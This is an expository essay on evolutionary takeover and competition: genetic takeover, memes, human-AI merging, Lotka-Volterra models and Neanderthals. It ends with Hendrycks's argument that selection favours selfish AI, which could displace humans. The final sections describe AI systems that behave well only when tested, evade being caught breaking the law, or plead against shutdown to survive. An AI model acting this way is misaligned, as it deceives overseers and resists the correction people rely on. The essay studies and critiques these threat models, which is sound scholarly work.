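More accurate copying allows longer genomes. A coronavirus's RNA has some 30,000 units, so at an error rate of one in 100,000, about 74 per cent of copies would be exact. *E. coli* has 4.6 million units of DNA, and at the same error rate only about one copy in 10²⁰ would be exact. Enzymes that check and repair its DNA help the bacterium keep errors to about one in every few billion units.

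An RNA sequence can act as a template for DNA, so the genes of RNA organisms could pass into the new material unit by unit. Clay has no such correspondence with nucleotides, so Cairns-Smith's takeover would have lost the old information along with the old material. DNA replaced RNA as the store of genetic information in cells, but every cell still needs RNA to carry instructions from DNA to the ribosome, bring amino acids there and join them together.

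Proteins took over most of the cell's chemical work from RNA because they are usually better at it, but they never acquired a general system of heredity. A cell cannot use the sequence of one protein to make another. Misfolded proteins called prions can pass on their shape, but not their sequence. A product can therefore surpass its maker in capability and take over most of its work without becoming a replicator.

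### Culture and machines as replicators

Moravec applied the idea of genetic takeover to the future in *Mind Children* (1988). Human genes produced brains that could learn from other people, and knowledge then accumulated outside the genes, in skills, books and machines. Culture first helped humans survive, much as organic molecules first helped clay, and it has so far needed people to maintain it. Moravec expected intelligent robots to maintain and improve culture, including their own design, without people. Human DNA would then be "out of a job", and he welcomed that prospect.

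Dawkins described culture as a second system of heredity in *The Selfish Gene* and coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that passes from brain to brain by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. Memes can spread without helping anyone's genes. A gene that made people celibate would soon die out, but the ideal of celibacy can pass from priests to the boys they train.

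The psychologist Susan Blackmore developed the theory of memes in *The Meme Machine* (1999) and later added a third replicator to genes and memes. In 2008 she called it the "teme", short for technological meme. It would be information that machines copy, vary and select by themselves. A joke that someone forwards by phone is still an ordinary meme, because a person chose it.

### Whether the newcomer has its own heredity

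Something called a replicator may lack heredity. In 2000 the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that a true copy must resemble the earlier thing that caused it and must also inherit from that thing the information that makes them alike. One person's laughter can set off another's, for example, but the second person already knew how to laugh. Sperber thought that much of culture spreads partly in this way, with people using what they already know to reconstruct what they hear. Written texts and computer files meet his requirements more easily than gossip does.

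A replicator may need help with copying, as Butler's example of plants and bees showed. But a virus, which depends on cells to copy it, could not replace all cellular life, because it would then have no way to reproduce. For a complete takeover, the new replicator must therefore have heredity and be able to reproduce without the older one.

| Newer form | Do differences pass from copy to copy? | Could copying continue without the older replicator? |
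|---|---|---|
| Organic genes in Cairns-Smith's theory | Yes, from the fourth step | Yes, from the fifth step |
| DNA | Yes | No, cells still need RNA |
| Proteins | No, except for the shape of prions | No |
| Memes | Partly | No, they need human brains |
| Computer files | Yes | Only until the hardware or power fails |

Computer files are already copied more accurately than memes, so Blackmore's proposal is plausible as far as copying goes. Moravec's proposal requires much more, because people still build the chips, factories and power stations that the copying depends on. A machine takeover would not be complete until machines could build these too.

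### Absorption into a larger whole

A new replicator and an old one can also combine. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight large changes in how living things store and pass on information. After many of them, things that had reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. For example, separate genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells joined into animals and plants. The list also includes the change from RNA to DNA and protein, so a takeover can be a major transition.

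Mitochondria, which supply most of the usable energy in complex cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside another kind of microbe, an archaeon, probably more than 1.5 billion years ago. They have since lost most of their genes or passed them to the host's nucleus, and they can no longer live alone. Human mitochondria have 37 genes left and use more than a thousand proteins encoded by genes in the nucleus.

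The bacterium's descendants, mitochondria, live in nearly every animal, plant and fungus, and a single human cell may have hundreds or thousands of them. But they lost control, which counts as displacement under the definition used here. So a lineage that merges with a newcomer can still be displaced if it loses control.

The arrangement is stable because a mitochondrion usually leaves descendants only if the body around it does. Some conflict remains where this is not quite true. In many flowering plants, mitochondria pass through seeds but not pollen, while nuclear genes pass through both. Some of these mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen, which can leave it more resources for seeds.

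### Humans and AI as one individual

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks that humans and AI could merge in a similar way. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he asks readers to imagine an AI device that adapts to its owner, and a law that requires everyone to carry one and copy its contents onto a new device for each child. The device cannot reproduce by itself, but pairs of one person and one device vary, leave offspring and resemble their parents. If the differences also affect how many children people have, the pairs meet Lewontin's conditions. Rainey expects people to become so dependent on their devices that the law would eventually be unnecessary.

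He compares the law to scaffolding and illustrates it with bacteria. Researchers put equal numbers of red and green cells into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of these communities and used each survivor to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over after 35 rounds, but both colours persisted when they chose the communities closest to an even mixture. Selection among groups can therefore keep competitors together, at least while someone enforces it. Rainey relies on mathematical models for the claim that the bacteria can evolve a partnership that would outlast the enforcement, which the experiment did not show.

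People inherit and depend on tools such as hammers, but Rainey argues that their dependence on AI could grow much faster. AI can learn from a person and influence what that person does next, while a hammer barely responds to its user.

Shared software is a more serious difficulty. Rainey points out that people and their gut microbes would evolve as units if children got their microbes only from their mothers and picked up none later. An update that a company sends to every device removes the differences between families, as microbes from outside do. Software also changes many times within a human generation, which lasts more than twenty years. Under present conditions, selection on pairs of people and devices would probably be very weak.

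In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, of the University of Montpellier, considered AI that does not reproduce. The opening of their article, reproduced in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes a diffuse system that becomes embedded throughout society and probably modifies its own code. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they suggest that humans could supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information. They see early signs of this arrangement in AI's influence on people's choice of partners, careers and education.

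Selection could not act on a single worldwide system of this kind, because it would have no rivals. Bownds takes the article to mean that cultures combined with different AI systems could compete. Rainey's 2023 paper gives a reason for doubt, since one society may expand and replace another, but societies, unlike beehives, do not leave offspring that resemble them. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey 2026) accepts that AI that persists without reproducing can change how selection acts on humans, but says this alone does not make humans and AI a new individual.

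The 2026 paper also generalizes the theory. Most accounts of major transitions begin with separate lineages that join together, as the bacterial ancestors of mitochondria and their hosts did. Rainey adds that a lineage could produce a new component from within, which its offspring then inherit as part of themselves. He calls this an autogenic transition and thinks AI passed from parents to children would be the clearest candidate. AI systems that reproduced independently could instead form partnerships with humans, as those bacteria did with their hosts.

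Businesses might change sooner than families. Rainey notes that firms vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. A firm could have something like offspring if its knowledge, routines and training methods were stored in an AI system that could run a new firm elsewhere and recruit people. Competition would then favour the firms that produced the most reliable copies. Rainey expects such firms to select and keep employees according to how well they comply with the system. Firms could multiply within months, much faster than human generations.

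It is also unclear who would control such a combination. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion. Rainey argues that the lineage that begins a transition is not guaranteed control, so humans could end up like mitochondria. Hochberg is less worried. He says in the Max Planck release that the change would not be "necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier transitions, which led to more stable forms of life. But a stable whole may still be bad for its parts. A cell benefits when it can destroy faulty mitochondria, and people would have reason to fear being treated similarly.

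All of this is speculative. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's latest paper does not predict such a transition. Shi's *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026) adds that humans and AI could evolve as one individual without forming a single mind, because a single mind would need further organization.

### Tools, parts and rivals

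A lineage can also give rise to something that harms it. A facial cancer of Tasmanian devils began in the cells of one animal and now spreads to others through bites. A dog cancer that spreads mainly through mating has outlived the dog it came from by thousands of years. Rainey uses these cancers to show that a part of an organism can become an independent lineage. But these cancers still use DNA and reproduce by ordinary cell division, so they are not a new kind of replicator. They also need living hosts, so they could not replace them.

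Whether a product harms its host depends partly on how it spreads. In 1999 Sharon Messenger and colleagues grew a virus in bacteria, letting some groups of the virus infect new cells every day and others only every eight days. In between, the virus could pass only from a cell to its daughters. The viruses that could infect new cells every day evolved to make more copies of themselves and did more damage to their hosts.

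The examples suggest three sets of conditions:

- A product stays a tool if it has no heredity of its own, or if its makers still choose which versions to copy and can stop the copying. Hammers and most software are tools in this sense.
- A product becomes a part if it regularly passes to offspring along with its makers' own heredity, and if neither can reproduce well without the other. Mitochondria meet this condition, but a phone handed to a child does not, because the child could replace it with any other.
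- A product becomes a rival if it has its own heredity and can spread at its makers' expense without their consent. To replace them completely, it must also be able to obtain materials, energy and copying machinery without them.

A product can move from one of these conditions to another. In Cairns-Smith's theory, organic molecules began as an aid to clay, became a second set of genes in the same organism, and finally became the only genes left. If something like this can happen, a product that has become an inherited part may still replace the lineage that made it.

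## When newcomers replace older forms and when they coexist

A new replicator that no longer needs its makers may replace them or live alongside them indefinitely. Population biologists have worked out when each happens, starting with how quickly a fitter variant gains on a less fit one.

### How a small advantage spreads

Let p be the newcomer's share of a mixed population. Its odds are p/(1 − p), so a share of 1 per cent gives odds of 1 to 99. If the newcomer has a selective advantage s, its odds grow by a factor of about e^s in each generation. After t generations,

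pₜ/(1 − pₜ) = e^(st) × p₀/(1 − p₀).

A rise from 1 to 99 per cent multiplies the odds by 99 × 99 = 9,801, so it takes

t = ln(9,801)/s ≈ 9.19/s

generations. That is about 919 generations for a 1 per cent advantage and 92 for a 10 per cent one. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks get through 919 generations in about four and a half months, while humans would need some 23,000 years. Biologists also use the formula in reverse. They mix two strains, measure their proportions before and after several generations, and calculate s from the change in the odds, as *FREQ-Seq2* does for evolved bacteria and their ancestor.

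The formula leaves out luck, which matters most while the newcomer is rare. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a single mutant with a small advantage s has about a 2s chance of founding a lasting lineage. A mutant with a 1 per cent advantage therefore dies out about 98 times in 100.

The formula also describes shares rather than numbers. If two strains of bacteria grow in a surplus of broth, the slower strain's share falls towards zero while its numbers keep rising. Competition eliminates it only if the broth, or something else that both strains need, runs short.

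### Exclusion and coexistence

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, working separately in the 1920s and early 1930s, wrote equations for two forms that compete for limited resources:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + βN₁)/K₂)

N₁ is the number of individuals of the older form, and N₂ is the number of newcomers. The r's are their growth rates when there is plenty of room, and each K is the number of that form the environment could support if it lived there alone. The coefficient α is the harm one newcomer does to the older form, relative to the harm done by one more individual of the older form. If α is 1, the two do equal harm, and if α is 0, newcomers do not affect the older form. β measures the older form's effect on newcomers in the same way.

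The outcome depends on whether each form can increase when it is rare and the other has filled the environment. A few newcomers will multiply among the older form if K₂ > βK₁, and a few survivors of the older form will recover among newcomers if K₁ > αK₂.

| Can newcomers increase when rare? | Can the older form recover when rare? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, K₂ > βK₁ | No, K₁ < αK₂ | The newcomer excludes the older form |
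| Yes, K₂ > βK₁ | Yes, K₁ > αK₂ | The two coexist |
| No, K₂ < βK₁ | Yes, K₁ > αK₂ | The newcomer fails |
| No, K₂ < βK₁ | No, K₁ < αK₂ | Whichever has a large enough head start wins |

Suppose that the environment could support 1,000 of the older form or 1,200 newcomers. If they use exactly the same resources, α and β are both 1. Newcomers can then invade, because 1,200 is more than 1,000, and the older form cannot recover, so it disappears. If they overlap only partly and α and β are both 0.5, each can increase when rare. The populations settle at

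N₁ = (K₁ − αK₂)/(1 − αβ) = 400/0.75 ≈ 533

N₂ = (K₂ − βK₁)/(1 − αβ) = 700/0.75 ≈ 933.

The two forms coexist because each limits its own growth more than the other's. But the older form has lost almost half its numbers, so coexistence can include substantial displacement.

The Russian biologist Georgy Gause saw both outcomes in the 1930s, when he grew single-celled organisms of the genus *Paramecium* in glass tubes. *P. aurelia* drove out *P. caudatum* when both ate the same bacteria. *P. caudatum* and *P. bursaria* coexisted because *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast at the bottom of the tube.

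Growth rates do not appear in the conditions for exclusion or coexistence. Fast breeding helps a newcomer fill an empty environment, but in a crowded one the outcome depends on how many of each form the resources can support and how much the forms' needs overlap. Greater capability therefore helps a newcomer displace its rivals only if it changes those quantities.

### Descendants against their ancestors

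A new variant only has to beat the rivals around it, so a descendant might lose to a distant ancestor if the two competed. Biologists can test this by thawing frozen microbes and growing them with their descendants.

In Lenski's experiment, the descendants have kept getting better at beating the original strain. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Richard Lenski reported contests between the ancestor and bacteria from as late as generation 50,000. They measured fitness, w, as the ratio of the two types' growth rates during a contest, and compared two curves:

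w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950.

The first curve levels off at a fitness of about 1.70. The second rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit, and it fitted the results much better. It gives a fitness of about 1.70 at generation 50,000. Bacteria with that fitness, starting in equal numbers with the ancestor, would outnumber it by about eight to one after a day in the flask.

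*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reports more than 1,100 further contests with samples from nine of the twelve populations. This time the opponent was a strain from generation 40,000, which made small differences easier to measure. Average fitness rose by 5.1 per cent between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The curve without a ceiling had predicted a rise of 3.9 per cent, and the curve with a ceiling had predicted only 1.3 per cent. The method assumes that fitness is transitive, meaning that if C beats B and B beats A, C will beat A by the margin those two results imply. Arjan de Visser and Lenski had earlier tested this assumption with 21 samples from one of the populations and found no significant exceptions.

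Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams grew yeast on scarce glucose and reported in 1983 that each new clone outcompeted the one before it, but later clones could lose to much earlier ones. *Hunger Artists* treats this as one of the founding results of experimental evolution.

In *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020) doubt that those clones formed a single line of descent. Paquin and Adams had inferred four successive takeovers in 245 generations of one type of yeast and six in 305 generations of another. But even a mutation with a 30 per cent advantage, about the largest known under those conditions, would need some 150 generations to take over a population of 4 billion cells. The clones probably came from several lineages growing side by side rather than descending from one another.

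Buskirk and colleagues found a clearer case in a population that had evolved for 1,000 generations. Yeast from generation 335 was 3.8 per cent fitter than the ancestor, and yeast from generation 1,000 was 1.2 per cent fitter than yeast from generation 335. The generation-1,000 yeast should have beaten the ancestor by about 5 per cent, but it often lost.

The cause was a virus in the ancestral yeast that makes a toxin and also makes its host immune to it. The virus passes only from a cell to its offspring, but each cell contains about a hundred virus particles, which compete with one another. Mutant viruses that no longer made the toxin outcompeted the others, and their hosts lost nothing, because every neighbouring cell was immune. Once the toxin had gone, immunity no longer mattered, and the viruses lost that too. Meanwhile, mutations in the yeast's own genes had improved its growth. The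 final yeast could therefore outgrow its immediate predecessors, but the ancestor's toxin killed it. When the researchers removed the virus from the ancestor, the final yeast outcompeted it by 4.3 per cent.

The result also depended on the starting numbers. A large population of ancestors releases more toxin than a small one, so the final yeast could win only if it started out common enough.

Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, compare the yeast to rock-paper-scissors. Rocks might evolve into paper and paper into scissors, with each step an improvement, but the scissors would still lose to the original rocks.

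Among 142 related populations in the yeast experiment, about half had lost some or all of their ability to kill by generation 1,000, and about a tenth had also lost immunity. The changes involved in the circle were therefore common, although Buskirk and colleagues demonstrated a complete circle in only one lineage. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports similar failures of transitivity in several sets of three strains, where the observed fitness typically differed from the predicted value by around 20 per cent.

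The yeast probably differed from Lenski's bacteria because they competed in different ways. His bacteria compete mostly by growing on a small supply of glucose, so improvements add up. The yeast could also win by poisoning their rivals, and they lost their defence against the poison when nothing around them used it. In most lineages such a loss hardly matters, because distant ancestors are already dead. But the makers of a constructed successor may still be alive, and machines that had improved only by competing with other machines might have lost something they would need against people.

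### Replacement in the fossil record

Fossils show many groups giving way to others, but the newcomer may not have caused the older group's decline. Packham (2015), in *The role of species competition in biodiversity*, explains that palaeontologists distinguish active displacement, in which the newcomer outcompetes the older group, from passive replacement, in which the older group holds the newcomer back until declining for some other reason.

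The spread of mammals after the dinosaurs is the standard example of passive replacement. Mammals had lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, mostly as small animals. They took over the roles of large animals only after a meteorite impact about 66 million years ago had killed every dinosaur except the birds, so mammals did not displace the dinosaurs.

The earlier rise of the dinosaurs is less clear. *Digestive contents and food webs record the advent of dinosaur supremacy* notes that about 30 million years passed between the first dinosaurs and their dominance of ecosystems. Many of their rivals died out during that time. Some palaeontologists think dinosaurs had better bodies or feeding habits, while others think they spread after chance removed their competitors.

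In 1996 Michael Benton tested how often competition could explain such changes among tetrapods, the group that includes amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. He sorted 840 families by region, body size, diet and habitat, and the University of Bristol's *Fossil tetrapod families* lists his data. If one family had displaced another, the two should have overlapped in these respects, and the older one should have dwindled as the newer one spread. Benton's counts did not support a general pattern of this kind. Tetrapods diversified mostly as new families took up new diets and habitats, and the number of families has closely tracked the number of ecological roles they fill. His categories were broad, though, and competition between species within a family would not have shown up.

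North American dogs provide better evidence of active displacement. Daniele Silvestro and colleagues (2015) studied about 1,500 fossils of 120 species in the dog family and 744 fossils from five other carnivore families. Alisson (2015), in *Competition for resources caused extinction of canid lineages*, describes how three groups of dogs coexisted for a long time. The Borophaginae, or bone-crushers, gradually grew larger and began to resemble the older Hesperocyoninae, whose extinction rate rose. Cats then arrived from Eurasia about 20 million years ago. As the cats diversified, both groups declined, and the Borophaginae died out about 4 million years ago. The third group, the Caninae, survived and includes every living dog, wolf and fox. Silvestro and colleagues suspect that its members were different enough from cats and the other dogs to avoid the worst of the competition.

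Their evidence is a correlation between the rise of some groups and the decline of others. A later analysis, *Ecological and spatial overlap indicate interspecific competition during North American canid radiation* (2026), estimated more directly which dogs had lived in the same places and had similar teeth and body sizes. It found that competition slowed the formation of new species early in the family's history but had no association with extinction. It measured competition among dogs, so it does not show whether cats drove out the older groups. *High Competition and Selective Extinction*, which covers 17 families of carnivores in North America and Eurasia, found that competition affected diversification on both continents. It also found that competition sometimes promoted diversity, as neighbouring species came to use different resources, and that cooling climates helped determine which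 forms died out.

Cats, dogs and other carnivores from North America may not have displaced the sparassodonts, South America's native marsupial-like predators, even though they arrived around the time the sparassodonts disappeared. Because of that timing, biologists long treated the disappearance as a classic case of competitive exclusion. But *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* found that the number of incoming carnivores had no detectable effect on how fast sparassodont species formed or died out. *No evidence for niche competition* reaches a similar conclusion about the sabre-toothed species.

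Bacteria are the clearest case of coexistence. They have survived for billions of years as far more capable organisms evolved alongside them, and Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that bacteria contain about 35 times as much carbon as all animals combined. Large animals cannot live on the chemicals in deep rock, as some bacteria do, and they supply bacteria with food and places to live, both while alive and after death.

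Bacteria have been displaced more by other bacteria than by animals. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen released by photosynthetic bacteria began to build up in the air and poisoned many microbes. Microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen disappeared from the earth's surface, but they still thrive in mud, deep rock and animal guts, where oxygen does not reach.

### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals had no such lasting refuge from *Homo sapiens*, although part of their ancestry survived. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* places the main spread of modern humans across Eurasia around 45,000 years ago and the end of the Neanderthals between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. That leaves roughly 5,000 years, or 200 generations. By the odds formula, a newcomer needs an advantage of only 4.6 per cent a generation to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in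 that time. Such a small difference would hardly show in stone tools and bones, so archaeologists may never be able to measure it.

Modern humans may not have needed an advantage to replace Neanderthals. Neanderthal groups were small, and some researchers think that inbreeding and bad luck were enough to wipe them out. Climate change is another possible cause. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* reports that European Neanderthals had already retreated to a smaller area and then spread again from south-western France about 65,000 years ago, which left them with little genetic variety. These explanations can all be partly true.

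Interbreeding could also have absorbed the original population through genetic dilution. If immigrants make up 2.3 per cent of the parents in every generation, the original population's share of ancestry falls to 1 per cent after 200 generations, even if parents in both groups have the same number of children.

Ancient DNA shows plenty of interbreeding, but not the pattern that simple dilution would leave. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) uses human remains from Germany and Czechia to date the interbreeding that gave people outside Africa their Neanderthal DNA. It took place about 45,000 to 49,000 years ago, and that DNA makes up roughly 2 per cent of their genomes today. Different people carry different pieces, and in 2014 Benjamin Vernot and Joshua Akey recovered about a fifth of the Neanderthal genome from 665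 living people.

*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* found no evidence of recent modern human ancestry in ten Neanderthals who lived between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. Such ancestry would be expected if immigrants had slowly diluted the Neanderthals. Inherited stretches of DNA get shorter over the generations, so recent mixing would have left several stretches of modern human DNA longer than 1 centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance. The longest candidate was 0.41 centimorgans. Some early modern humans from Romania and Bulgaria, however, had recent Neanderthal ancestors. Perhaps most children of mixed parentage grew up among modern humans, though ten genomes from one region cannot rule out dilution elsewhere.

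Much earlier, genes had moved the other way. *A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins* reviews evidence that Neanderthals got about 5 per cent of their ancestry from relatives of modern humans between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. The populations mixed in both periods, but Neanderthals disappeared as a separate people only at the end of the later one. Modern humans probably displaced them and absorbed a small part of their ancestry, but it is much less certain that greater capability was the reason.

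### What the fourth premise requires

The equations and the best cases support the claim that more capable newcomers displace older forms when both need the same limiting resource, the newcomer's abilities help it get or use that resource, and the older form has no refuge.

Newcomers can also destroy older forms without competing for their food. New Zealand's moa, large flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of the arrival of people, who hunted them for meat. Photosynthetic bacteria harmed older microbes by adding oxygen to the air. In both cases, survival depended on having a place the hunters or the oxygen could not reach.

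A defender of the fourth premise must therefore identify what the makers would lose and show how the newcomer would take or ruin it. The defender must also show that the makers could not switch to another resource or use their head start to stop the newcomer, and that the newcomer would not need to keep them. For humans and AI, the resources would include energy, land and income. If the newcomer instead absorbed its makers into a larger whole, the defender would have to show that the makers lost control within it.

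If displacement means only that makers lose control, they can be displaced and still survive in a refuge, as long as the newcomer decides whether they keep it. Chimpanzees still live in African forests, but humans largely decide how much of the forest remains.

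## The argument that competition selects AI systems that displace humans

Humans are now building AI systems that may one day outdo them, and competition partly decides which systems spread. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this competition will favour systems that serve people badly and could end in human extinction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. His argument has four steps:

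1. AI systems vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection.
2. Competition among firms and among armed forces makes this selection strong.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The systems that spread most will therefore serve human interests poorly.

He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a thing's own information at the expense of others, whether or not anyone intends it. His example from nature is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant. An AI system that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed is often selfish in the same sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extends the word to systems that help people develop more intelligent but less understandable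 AI, because people then have less control over how that AI works.

This broad definition makes the third step easier to accept and the fourth harder. A combine harvester that replaces farm workers would presumably count as selfish under it, even though most people gain from cheaper bread.

### How strong the selection is

Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because armies, companies and individuals want them for different purposes. He thinks new versions are almost guaranteed to resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and adapt existing models and reuse designs and data that worked before, even when they train a new model from scratch.

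The geneticist Preston Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, grants that the argument has some merit but says that AI largely lacks several things that usually drive natural selection, including a regular source of truly new variation, large populations of variants, reproduction, and generations that live and die.

Mortality is the least important item on Hendrycks's list, since selection can work without deaths, as it does among bacteria with plenty of broth. Population size matters more. Selection has no differences to act on among a million copies of one model, and if a few companies release a few leading models each year, luck or one manager's taste may decide which succeeds. Hendrycks forecasts that the number of variants will grow as users customise their systems and AI systems start to design others, perhaps with generations lasting minutes.

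As evidence that competition already shapes AI, Hendrycks compares two chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself. It mastered other games too, but its makers could not work out its reasoning by inspecting the program. Developers of large language models later discovered some of the models' abilities only after release. At each stage, developers gave up some understanding of their systems to get better performance.

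War could push people further towards handing control to AI. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they use them, but certain defeat if the enemy uses such weapons and they don't. They might well take the risk.

The history of chess programs supports the claim that developers will give up transparency for better performance. It is weaker evidence that competition makes AI systems selfish, because AlphaZero is no more likely than Deep Blue to act against the people who run it.

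### Drives that machines may not have

Hendrycks gives examples of how selfish traits could spread. One company tells its AI system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, people can easily switch off a system that their daily work doesn't depend on, but they hesitate to switch off one that runs their payroll. After some years, more of the systems that people depend on will remain.

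Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already rejected the idea that intelligent machines would want to take over in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* quotes their claim that intelligence does not create a drive for domination "any more than horns do". LeCun has since added that even among humans, the cleverest do not dominate the rest.

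The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Estep replies that today's leading models have no such fixed goal, since each user gives them a new one. He thinks models that appear to resist shutdown are imitating human behaviour from their training text.

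LeCun and Zador may be right about machines as engineers first build them. But their reason is that AI did not evolve, and that reason stops applying if AI systems later undergo selection. A system also doesn't need to want anything to survive, as the payroll system above shows. Even imitating a desire to survive could help a system last, since, as Hendrycks points out, people may be more inclined to keep a system that pleads with them not to turn it off.

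### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen made a different complaint in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He said that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent based on verbal arguments, although biology and economics have plenty of formal models he could have used. Cowen wanted a model to include two more factors. First, people will copy and recommend the systems that please them, at least in the early years, and few people want a ruthless assistant. Second, people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to results when an employer cannot watch the work. In theory, such a contract can get the best possible work from an agent that is indifferent to risk.

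The second idea works only if AI systems respond to rewards, which is unclear if they have no lasting goals. The first is easy to put into a toy model. Suppose selfish systems perform better than honest ones and so spread faster by a fraction a in each round, while users catch and withdraw a fraction d of them. The ratio of selfish to honest systems is then multiplied each round by

(1 + a)(1 − d),

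so selfish systems gain ground only if d is less than a/(1 + a). With a 10 per cent advantage, users must catch at least 9.1 per cent of them every round to hold them back. If users catch only 5 per cent, selfish systems go from 1 to 99 per cent of the total in about 209 rounds.

In these terms, Hendrycks expects a to be high because scruples are a disadvantage in competition, and d to be low because capable systems can behave well when tested. He compares these systems to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions only when it detected an inspection. Cowen expects buyers to keep d high enough. Neither has measured a or d.

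The Volkswagen case also shows a limit to what buyers can do. The fumes harmed everyone who breathed them, but the cars ran well, so drivers had little reason to stop buying them. Outside researchers and regulators exposed the cheating. If a selfish AI system harms mainly people other than its owner, letting owners choose between systems will not remove it.

### Why altruism might not extend to humans

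Natural selection has often produced altruism. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, and worker bees die defending the hive. Hendrycks considers the main mechanisms proposed to explain such behaviour and argues that none of them would protect people from AI.

Kin selection is the easiest to state exactly. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative if

rb > c,

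where c is the cost to the helper's own reproduction, b is the benefit to the relative's, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. Between a person and an AI system r is about zero, so no benefit is large enough. He adds that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI, and that nobody would want AI to treat people as people treat cows.

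Language models are not humans' kin in Hamilton's sense, even though they learn from human writing and Estep regards them as already carrying human values. Saving a person's life does not produce more copies of the system that did it unless people then choose to copy helpful systems, which would be a form of reciprocity.

Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, which is why people often cooperate with one another but seldom with ravens. Hendrycks expects advanced AI systems to trade favours and build reputations among themselves and to leave humans out. Selection between groups would not help either, because a group of AI systems that had to carry slower human members would lose to a group without them. It might even make matters worse by encouraging hostility to outsiders, as in chimpanzees, which are often generous within their own troop and violent towards neighbouring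 ones.

Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent AI systems will be more moral. He argues that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them, and he doubts that anyone should rely on all three. For instance, a system that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might replace humans with digital minds that use less space and energy.

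These arguments are strongest for a world where people no longer decide which AI systems are copied. As long as people make that decision, helping them is one of the best ways for a system to spread.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes several partial defences and hopes that each will cover gaps in the others:

- **Better objectives.** Developers could have an AI system simulate a "moral parliament", in which ethical theories hold seats in proportion to how likely people think they are to be true. If utilitarians had 40 per cent of the seats and two rival schools 30 per cent each, they would have to bargain, which makes extreme decisions less likely.
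- **Internal checks.** A separate module could act as a conscience and block harmful actions, and inspectors could look for signs of deception inside the system.
- **A "Leviathan".** Many AI systems could band together with people to restrain any one that tried to seize power, much as human groups have resisted bullies and tyrants.
- **Regulation.** Governments could approve AI systems before release, as they do with aircraft, and sign treaties to limit an arms race.

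He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, or building any that can suffer, because rights would make it harder for people to choose which systems survive.

Hendrycks admits that each of these could fail. The Leviathan would be useless against a system stronger than all the others combined, and disastrous if its members turned on humanity. It is also hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that AI systems will cooperate more readily with one another than with people. A conscience or a cautious objective may make a system less competitive, so the pressure he describes would select against such systems. International agreement to reduce competition addresses the cause directly, and he ends by urging companies and countries to seek it.

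### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose control even if no AI system sought power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they need people to function.

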